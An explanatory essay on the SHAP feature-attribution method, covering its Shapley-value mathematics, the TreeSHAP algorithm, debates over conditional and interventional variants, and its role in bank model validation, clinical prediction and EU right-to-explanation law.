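# Scott Lundberg's SHAP and Its Influence on Interpretability Research and AI Regulation

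## What SHAP computes and why it spread

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. The free software that implements it has the same name. Scott Lundberg, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Su-In Lee, the professor he worked with, presented the method in 2017 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A model takes features, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and credit history, and returns a prediction, such as the chance of default. SHAP splits that prediction into one number per feature.

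Lundberg came to the problem through a project to predict adverse events during medical procedures, which he described in an interview with Podcast.__init__, a programme about the Python programming language. The model could warn doctors, but they wanted to know how to respond, since a warning without a reason left them to check everything.

One solution is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a points system that anyone can add up by hand. Lundberg's group tried linear models early on, and in a later talk, *Explainable Machine Learning with Shapley Values*, he said that a simple model is probably the cleanest solution if it is accurate enough. The alternative is to keep a complex model that people cannot read directly and compute a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training. SHAP takes this second approach. Its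 output is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as a property of the model's own structure. By that definition, a bank could have an attribution for every loan it refused and still have a model that is not interpretable.

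### Dividing a prediction

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among players who contributed unequally. Each player receives their Shapley value, which is the average amount they add across all the orders in which the group could have assembled. In SHAP, the features are the players, and a feature joins the group when the calculation starts using its actual value.

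A hypothetical lender's model predicts an average default risk of 16%, but it predicts 26% for one applicant, who wants to know where the extra ten points come from. The model uses two features, a high debt-to-income ratio (A) and a recent missed payment (B). The expected prediction is 20% when only A is known, 18% when only B is known, and 26% when both are known.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
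| A first, then B | 4 (16 to 20) | 6 (20 to 26) |
| B first, then A | 8 (18 to 26) | 2 (16 to 18) |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

So A gets 6 points and B gets 4, for a total of 10. The order matters because the two features interact. A alone adds 4 points and B alone adds 2, and the other 4 appear only when both are present. Averaging over the orders splits those 4 equally.

For any number of features the formula is

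$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The attribution for feature i is φᵢ, N is the set of all features, and M is the number of features. S is any group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The term f_x(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S have the applicant's actual values, so the difference in square brackets is how much that prediction changes when i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) With two features, each fraction is one half, and the formula gives the same 6 and 4 as before.

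### What the 2017 paper added

Other researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models, and Lundberg and Lee list three such methods. Their framework put those three in one class with three others with quite different origins: LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. LIME fits a small linear model to the behaviour of the original model around a single prediction, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee show that all six methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature that is present.

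Lundberg and Lee then chose three properties that such an explanation should satisfy. Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature has at least as large an effect as before, regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution does not fall. Their theorem states that Shapley values are the only attributions in the class that meet all three conditions. LIME and DeepLIFT, as they then stood, therefore violated local accuracy or consistency in some cases. Lundberg and Lee repaired LIME by deriving the weights under which its regression returns Shapley values, and named the result Kernel SHAP.

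Lundberg and Lee argued that the three properties made the symmetry axiom from game theory redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) instead proves uniqueness with symmetry as a fourth requirement, and arrives at the same formula.

In the paper, Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They gave volunteers from an online labour market toy problems, such as a sickness score that depends on fever and cough, and asked them to divide credit for the result among the inputs. The most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. One problem had 30 participants and another had 52, so the test is evidence of little more than that SHAP's division looks fair to people in small cases.

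### Making it fast enough to use

The formula is hard to use in practice because it sums over every possible group of features. Thirty features make more than a billion groups, and the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient exact method for arbitrary models. Lundberg described two ways around this in the interview. A program can estimate the result from a sample of the orders, or it can handle only a class of models for which an exact shortcut exists.

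*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the shortcut for decision trees. A tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds a predicted value, and an ensemble adds up the predictions of hundreds of such trees. To compute f_x(S) for one tree, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch wherever the split uses a known feature. Where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Doing this separately for every group of features takes time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and M the number of features.

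Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, sends all the groups down the tree together. At each branch, it records what proportion of the groups would take it, separately for each group size because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. This reduces the running time to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For a model with 100 features and trees ten levels deep, a factor of 2^100 (a number with 31 digits) shrinks to a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of such a model with 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds.

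The same paper gave users of tree models a reason to switch to SHAP by showing that the feature-importance scores in popular packages could fall when a model relied more on a feature. In one example, a small tree predicts illness from fever and cough, and a second tree is identical except that a cough adds a further ten points to its output. Cough gets a lower importance score in the second tree under two standard methods, one based on how much each split reduces error and one that counts splits. The consistency property prevents this with SHAP values. The paper also introduced interaction values, which separate the joint effects of features from their individual effects. For the loan applicant, these would be 4 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 4 for the pair.

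Interaction values take more computation than ordinary SHAP values, so the shortcut for tree models matters most for them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that general-purpose sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the SHAP values for their kidney-disease data, and over three years to compute the interaction values.

### Into everyday practice

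Lundberg first wrote the code in Julia, a language for scientific computing, and released it as an open-source Python package after fellow students told him they wanted it too. TreeSHAP was then built into XGBoost and LightGBM, two leading packages for building tree ensembles, so their users could get SHAP values without installing anything else. This probably did as much to spread SHAP as the theorem did. Tree ensembles were the most popular non-linear models in use, according to the 2019 paper, and exact SHAP values for them now took very little computation.

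In slides from 2025 or later, *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine*, Lee wrote that the 2017 paper had been cited more than 50,000 times. The March 2026 edition of Paper Digest, an automated ranking, placed it second in influence among papers from the 2017 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An undated leaderboard entry for the Python package *shap* lists about 12.3 million downloads in 30 days, but that figure includes automated installations and so overstates the number of users. Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that the breadth of use had surprised him, and that it had been "fun and scary".

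Lundberg regards debugging as the easiest use of SHAP. In his talk, he described a model he had trained to predict repayment problems from loan applications. For an applicant he calls John, it predicted a 22% risk against a base rate of 16%. One of the features raising the prediction was a credit history of 46 years, although a long history normally reassures lenders. Lundberg plotted the attribution for credit history across all applicants and found that risk fell as histories lengthened, then began to rise at around 35 to 40 years. The model had learned to identify people of retirement age, which its accuracy score would not have revealed. Lundberg remarked that no one would want to use such a model in practice.

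To monitor a model, Lundberg divided its error among its features, as he had done with its output. He tested this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. He trained it on one year of records, ran it on the next three and a half years, and deliberately swapped the labels of two rooms during that period. The swap was not visible in the overall error, because the model had hundreds of other features and the error fluctuated anyway, but it was clear in the plot of the error for the room. The plots also revealed faults he had not introduced, including a temporary problem in the hospital's electronic records.

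### Many Shapley values

Shapley's formula requires a value for f_x(S), the prediction when some features are unknown, but most models cannot run with missing inputs. SHAP replaces the unknown features with values from reference data, called the background distribution, and averages the resulting predictions.

The choice of reference data can change whether an attribution is positive or negative. Suppose a linear model adds half a percentage point of risk for each point of debt-to-income ratio, and the applicant's ratio is 30. Against a background of all applicants, whose average ratio is 18, the attribution is plus 6 percentage points. Against a background of refused applicants, whose average is 34, it is minus 2, so the same debt ratio now counts in the applicant's favour.

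Choosing how to fill the blanks is harder when features are correlated. The conditional approach fills them from cases that resemble the applicant in the features already known. The interventional approach fills them from the whole background data, as if the known and unknown features were unrelated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional approach, but because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to the interventional approach.

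Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reviewed the variants in use and concluded that their disagreement left the uniqueness result "meaningless". The theorem determines how to divide the credit in a given game, but each variant specifies a different game. They also showed that the conditional approach can credit features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten available features, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

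In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) illustrate this with a simple example. A model returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both inputs are 1, the model's output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional approach assigns 0.25 to each input, although the second has no effect on the output. The interventional approach assigns the full 0.5 to the first. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional quantity, which SHAP treated as an approximation, was the right one and that SHAP's theoretical justification was wrong, so trying to improve the software with better conditional estimates was a mistake.

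The interventional approach also has a problem, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between approaches a catch-22. If one feature is the product of two others, filling it in independently creates cases that could not exist, and the explanation then depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates.

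They object to the conditional approach because redundant features change its results. If the loan example includes a feature C that is an exact copy of B, the predictions don't change. But by their formulas, A's share rises from 6 to about 6.7, while B and C get about 1.7 each, or 3.3 together, compared with 4 for B alone. If B were a protected characteristic and C a seemingly neutral proxy, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model because they disagreed on whether to count C. This seems a more serious objection than the credit given to unused inputs, which some auditors might want as a sign of a hidden proxy.

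Attributions also depend on the scale of the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that explaining the same model's probability, its log odds (the logarithm of the odds) or its final yes-or-no decision can change which feature ranks highest, and even the sign of an attribution.

### Lundberg's reply

Lundberg accepts that users must choose between the interventional and conditional approaches, but denies that this invalidates the method. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the interventional approach suits questions about a particular model and the conditional approach suits questions about the world that produced the data. They tested both on LendingClub loans by resetting each applicant's features to the average, one by one in order of attribution. The predicted risk of default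 fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40.

The loan result is weaker support than it looks because the model was linear. For a linear model, the interventional attribution is by definition the change that comes from resetting a feature to its average, so the ranking based on it was almost certain to do best. The gene result is less circular, and together the two results make it hard to argue that one approach is right for every purpose.

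In the interview, Lundberg said more simply that people should know what they are comparing with. Someone who blames a red light for being late to work means that the light could have been green, not that a helicopter could have picked them up. Listeners assume the usual alternative without thinking about it, but in software the settings determine the alternative, and a user who has a different one in mind will misread the numbers.

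Lundberg also asks users to consider the explanation error, his term for how far the simple explanation departs from the model it describes. In the loan example, SHAP describes the applicant as "16, plus 6 for A, plus 4 for B". With both features known, this gives the correct output of 26, as local accuracy guarantees. With A alone it gives 22 where the model gives 20, and with B alone it gives 20 where the model gives 18. These two-point gaps come from the interaction between A and B, which a single number for each feature does not show. A purely additive model has no such gaps, while a deep neural network may have large ones. For high-stakes decisions, Lundberg advises measuring the gaps to see how much the explanation leaves out.

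This is sound advice, but it does not resolve Sundararajan and Najmi's objection. The linear model with the debt ratio has an explanation error of zero against either background, yet its attribution is plus 6 against one and minus 2 against the other. Explanation error measures how much a summary loses once the comparison is fixed, and only the person asking can say which comparison is relevant.

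Six years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the step from model to game as a source of controversy. Sarpong and Commey, writing in July 2026, argue that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that studies at least state theirs. For the loan applicant, this would mean stating, beside the 6 and the 4, which group's average the 16% is, how the calculation filled in the unknown features, and whether the points are probabilities or log odds.

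## SHAP as evidence for bank supervisors and doctors

Attributions are most useful to people who know a subject well enough to notice when one looks wrong. On Podcast.__init__, Lundberg gave the example of a drug that doctors use to lower a patient's risk but prescribe only when they are worried about the patient. A prescription in the hospital records therefore shows both that the patient received the drug and that a doctor was concerned. The concern is the stronger signal, so a model trained on those records predicts a higher risk for patients who got the drug.

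In a hypothetical example, half of all patients get a drug. Those who don't get it have a 10% risk of a complication. For those who do, the drug lowers the risk from 30% to 24%. A model whose only feature is the prescription correctly predicts 10% for the first group and 24% for the second. The average prediction is 17%, so SHAP gives the drug a value of plus 7 points for every treated patient, although the drug actually lowers their risk by 6 points. The calculation is correct. The explanation error is zero, and with a single feature the conditional and interventional approaches agree. The SHAP value accurately describes the model, and the model accurately describes the records, but neither shows what would happen if the doctor withheld the drug.

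A doctor who saw the plus 7 would know that the drug doesn't do that, and would look for the cause. The accuracy score would give no reason to look, because the predictions are right. This is the best argument for showing attributions to experts. But anyone who mistook the number for the drug's effect would have a reason to stop treatment. Lundberg said that, according to such a model, the way to make a patient look healthy would be not to treat them. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call it a common misinterpretation to think that interventional SHAP gives insight into causal relationships in the world.

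### What a bank has to show

Under model risk management, the rules and checks by which a bank governs its models, sceptical experts who did not build a model examine it, usually before the bank first uses it. These validators compare the model's predictions with what later happened, monitor it for signs that its performance is declining, and assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense.

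SHAP is most useful for checking conceptual soundness. In a linear regression, a validator can check whether the weight on each feature is reasonable. An ensemble of hundreds of trees has no such weights, but a validator can plot a feature's attributions across all applicants, as Lundberg did for credit history, and check whether the pattern is reasonable. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) notes that validators and regulators mostly need this overall picture, while a customer wants to know about one decision.

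The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the Financial Stability Institute, a body within the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. It addresses a worry older than SHAP. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" gave no confidence in a bank's credit ratings if the bank's own staff did not understand it well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Lundberg and Lee for one way to explain such models. They also report a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which feature importance and SHAP were the methods that UK financial firms used most.

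Insurance supervisors have even named the technique. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, guidance that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published in July 2025 includes the option of allowing complex AI only alongside tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", provided that insurers recognise the tools' limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, insurers could choose a simpler model. One of the association's example sentences for policyholders attributes 40% of the impact on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. These percentages don't show whether driving history raised or lowered the premium, which a SHAP value would, or which other drivers the insurer used for comparison, which a SHAP value depends on.

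The American rules are looser. The main text for fifteen years was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011, six years before Lundberg and Lee's paper. In 2021 the OCC added a handbook booklet that dealt directly with explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, banks had to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use.

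On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the booklet. In the new guidance, the agencies accept that validators cannot always assess soundness from a model's theoretical construction. They suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models. SHAP is one of many such measures, and a bank could choose the comparison instead.

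The guidance is also not enforceable, so it does not require American banks to use SHAP. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, and said the framework was more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework sets no supervisory expectations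 for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Supervisors elsewhere have asked for more. In the 2023 draft of its guideline E-23, Canada's banking supervisor expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat an outside supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. Attributions alone would hardly meet the Emirati standard, since a bank can compute them without knowing anything about how the model works.

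Some advocates claim much more for SHAP than the regulators do. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) claims that SHAP can make a machine-learning model for bank capital fully auditable. The model uses Gaussian process regression, a flexible statistical method, to predict how stock indices would behave in a crisis, and a further calculation converts those predictions into a capital figure. The paper argues that SHAP values account for "every basis point" of the capital because they add up to the output.

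Adding up is a weak test, however. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, 6 and 4 add up to the extra ten points of risk, but so do 9 and 1. A more serious problem is that Vadrevu applies SHAP only to the final calculation, whose features are means and standard deviations that the Gaussian process models have already predicted. The attributions show how much of the capital figure comes from a predicted fall in European shares, but not why the model predicted that fall, which is what a supervisor worried about a black box would want to know.

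### How far validators can rely on the numbers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give supervisors a table of the general limitations of explanation techniques. An explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its decision. A small change in the input may produce a drastically different explanation. A pattern that holds in one set of cases may not hold in a broader population. There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading explanation can look plausible.

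A fraud detection test gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) trained several models on a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. They drew 30 samples of 200 transactions from the test data, ranked the features by SHAP importance in each sample, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them.

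XGBoost, a tree ensemble for which SHAP values are exact, scored 0.99. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, scored 0.50, and Uddin and Aziz advise caution about using its attributions in regulatory documents. SHAP's approximation for neural networks probably explains part of the gap. But the samples contained different transactions, so the test does not show whether SHAP produces the same attributions each time it is run on the same transaction. A model that relied on different features for different kinds of fraud would also score lower, even if its attributions were perfect.

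High agreement can be unhelpful too. A third model, which links transactions that share a card or a merchant, scored a perfect 1.00, but Uddin and Aziz were ranking 64 internal quantities that the network had computed from the original 431 features. Knowing that the same unnamed quantity always ranks first does not help a validator judge whether the model is sound.

They also explained the LSTM with two of SHAP's algorithms, one specific to neural networks and one that works on any model. On 200 transactions, the correlation between the two feature rankings was only 0.49. This disagreement is more worrying for a validator than the stability score, because both algorithms are supposed to estimate Shapley values for the same model. A bank that ran both could put whichever ranking looked better in its file.

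Uddin and Aziz tested whether the top-ranked features drove the predictions by keeping only those features, and then by removing them. With only its top five features, the LSTM scored 0.495, which they describe as near chance. XGBoost scored 0.500, so by this measure its very stable explanation was hardly any better. The removal results are hard to interpret, because removing the LSTM's top five features reduced its performance by 0.55, but removing the top ten reduced it by only 0.07. The study supports using tree ensembles if a bank wants consistent rankings, but it does not establish that those rankings are right.

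Testing an explanation by keeping only the features it names can also give the opposite verdict from testing it by removing them. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a high debt ratio or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the debt ratio passes the first test, because the debt ratio alone would lead to refusal. It fails the second because, with the debt ratio removed, the missed payment would still lead to refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests, and a third that checks how well attributions predict the effect of small changes, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. A validator therefore has to decide what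 counts as a good explanation before seeing the scores.

### What explanations add for doctors

The hospital project that led Lundberg to SHAP also produced Prescience, a system he and his colleagues presented in 2018. According to the systematic review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, Prescience uses data from standard operating-room sensors during general anaesthesia to predict the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. It also shows the anaesthetist which factors contribute to that risk.

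Prescience gives the anaesthetist a warning and an explanation together, so comparing doctors with and without it could not show which of the two had helped. That would require another group of doctors who saw the risk but not the reasons. A warning system can have a large effect without SHAP. The same review reports a randomised trial by Wijnberge and colleagues of a machine-learning system that warned of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. If the system had also displayed SHAP values, readers could easily have attributed that difference to them.

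*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed research published between January 2018 and March 2026. It found that machine-learning models consistently predicted outcomes around surgery better than conventional scores, but hospitals had mostly not adopted them at the bedside. SHAP was the dominant explanation method, and the field had no standard way to evaluate explanations.

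Wang and colleagues also credit SHAP with identifying "modifiable intraoperative targets", meaning things a doctor could change during an operation. Calling something a target implies that changing it would change the patient's outcome, which SHAP can't establish. The prescription in the earlier example is easy to modify and has a large attribution, but a doctor who acted on that attribution would do harm. Attributions can suggest targets worth testing, but confirming them takes a trial or a causal analysis.

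Even a doctor who only wants to understand the model can misinterpret SHAP values. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is minus 0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients of about the same age get similar values, which can be false. On a plot of many patients, the values are about zero at age 53, so the doctor might also conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if the patient were ten years older, which can also be false.

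The mistake about ageing is less obvious. The plot shows only the SHAP value for age, but changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values for other features. Chest pain during exercise, for instance, might raise the predicted risk only at certain ages. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the SHAP values for age rise with age across similar patients, although increasing this patient's age lowers the prediction. The plot is reliable only if the model is additive, or nearly so, among patients like this one.

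Ghassemi and colleagues raised a related objection about explanations in medicine in 2021. As Günther and colleagues quote them, explanation methods rely on humans "to decide what a given explanation might mean". Telling doctors to be careful does little to address this, because an additive model and a model with strong interactions can produce plots that look the same.

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies the explanation should do this work and attach the result as an "explanation card". For SHAP, the card plots the values for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. The provider then varies each patient's age, records how the prediction changes, and plots the largest and smallest changes as two lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as an approximate guide to how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the provider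 notes this on the card and warns the doctor not to read the plot that way.

This seems a good answer to the part of the objection about the model, because it replaces a general caution with a check of the particular case. It does not make the attribution causal, and for a model with strong interactions the card may only show that the explanation is of little use. It would also be a lot to read during an operation, with a separate plot for every feature.

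European law may give providers a reason to try something similar. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the professionals who use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers comply, although technical standards still in preparation will shape what compliance means in practice.

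### Using a simpler model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use inherently interpretable models instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite her argument that SHAP and LIME can be unfaithful to the model they explain. The gaps that Lundberg calls explanation error are one form of this unfaithfulness. A points system has no such gaps, but someone reading a SHAP or LIME explanation cannot tell from it alone when they matter.

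The usual reply to Rudin is that simple models predict less well, and the fraud study offers some support for this. XGBoost caught 40% of all the fraud, and 61% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. Logistic regression, a standard simple model, caught 36%, but only 27% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent, so investigators would spend far more time on honest customers. But this is not a fair test of Rudin's position, because Uddin and Aziz left to future work any comparison with more capable interpretable models, such as those that learn a separate curve for each feature and add the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a report in which Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict better.

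Lundberg made a different argument for attributions in his interview with Podcast.__init__. He said that people confuse being able to follow a model with being able to answer questions about it. He could write a small decision tree and trace every step in his head, yet still not know which feature mattered most. It is not necessarily the one at the top split, though that would be a natural guess. This is a good reason to compute SHAP values for simple models too, but not to prefer complex ones. When an attribution for a small tree looks odd, a validator can check it against the tree.

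A readable model does not prevent the mistake about the drug either. The model in that example has only one feature, and anyone could read from it that treated patients have a risk of 24% and untreated patients 10%. They would still need to know why doctors prescribe the drug to learn that it helps.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise: developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms simpler ones under a range of conditions. If the improvement were clear and large, a supervisor could accept a limited shortfall in explainability in return for safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to shut the model down quickly. Using the fraud figures, a bank could make a strong case for XGBoost over logistic regression. But it would find it much harder to justify XGBoost and SHAP if an additive model could catch as much fraud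 with 58% or 59% precision.

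## Whether SHAP can satisfy a right to explanation

Validators and doctors can compare an attribution with what they already know, but someone refused a loan usually knows nothing about the model, cannot run it, and may want to challenge the decision. A right to explanation legally entitles that person to learn how the automated decision was made. SHAP values are an obvious thing to include in the lender's letter, but people disagree about whether they would satisfy this right.

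### What European law requires

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, the year before Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP, so SHAP could not have influenced the regulation's wording. It can still influence what companies and courts accept as compliance.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are introductory statements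 that help courts interpret an EU law.

Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the sceptics read Article 22 as a protection against certain decisions and pointed out that recitals are not legally binding. Selbst and Powles thought this was the wrong question because the regulation's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

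Article 86 of the EU AI Act is more explicit. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must provide the explanation, so a loan applicant would ask the lender rather than the software company. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including employment, education and access to essential services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions a human makes based on the system's output. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

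Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86. But it postpones Article 6(2), which classifies the listed uses as high-risk, until 2 December 2027, as the law firm William Fry notes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The right is therefore in force before the provision that identifies the systems it covers, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right yet.

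### The case for SHAP

Christoph Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested that Shapley values might be the only compliant method where the law requires explanations, because they have a solid theory and divide effects fairly. He said that he was not a lawyer and that this was only his intuition.

Local accuracy partly supports the suggestion. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the reference prediction, so if a lender left out an embarrassing feature, the total would fall short. An applicant could notice this without knowing anything about the model.

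The claim that only SHAP can satisfy a right to explanation is hard to defend. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires numerical contributions from each feature that add up, as SHAP's do, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires only the main elements of a decision. According to *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), the European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act would have gone further by requiring developers to use "all technical means available", in line with the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. A court could have read that as covering a method as well known as SHAP. The final Act uses looser wording in Article 13.

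### What the court decided

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency replied that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

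A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to give her a list of the scores it had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

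In February 2025, the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

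The judgment largely settles the 2016–2017 dispute in favour of a right to explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided between a full right to explanation and a very limited "right to be informed", but the limited reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment.

In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the outcome to change. The Vienna court had asked whether a company must disclose the influence of each input variable on the rating, which is roughly what SHAP measures. The Court of Justice neither required nor excluded such attributions, since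 it offered its own example as only one possibility.

SHAP could also help meet the judgment's requirement that CK be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used. The interventional approach would suit this purpose. With the conditional approach, the letter could list data that the model never used, which would make it wrong on a point the court singled out.

### Equal attributions, different outcomes

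The harder requirement is to explain the procedure "actually applied", because two different procedures can produce identical SHAP values. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the average predicted risk is 16%. An applicant with a high debt ratio and a recent missed payment has a predicted risk of 26%. The lender compares her with a typical applicant who has neither problem and whose predicted risk is 16%.

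| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 16% | 16% |
| High debt ratio only | 21% | 16% |
| Missed payment only | 21% | 16% |
| Both problems | 26% | 26% |
| SHAP value of each | 5 points | 5 points |

In model one, each problem adds 5 points regardless of order. In model two, whichever problem comes first adds nothing and the other adds 10. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each problem gets 5 points in both models, and the lender would send the same letter in both cases.

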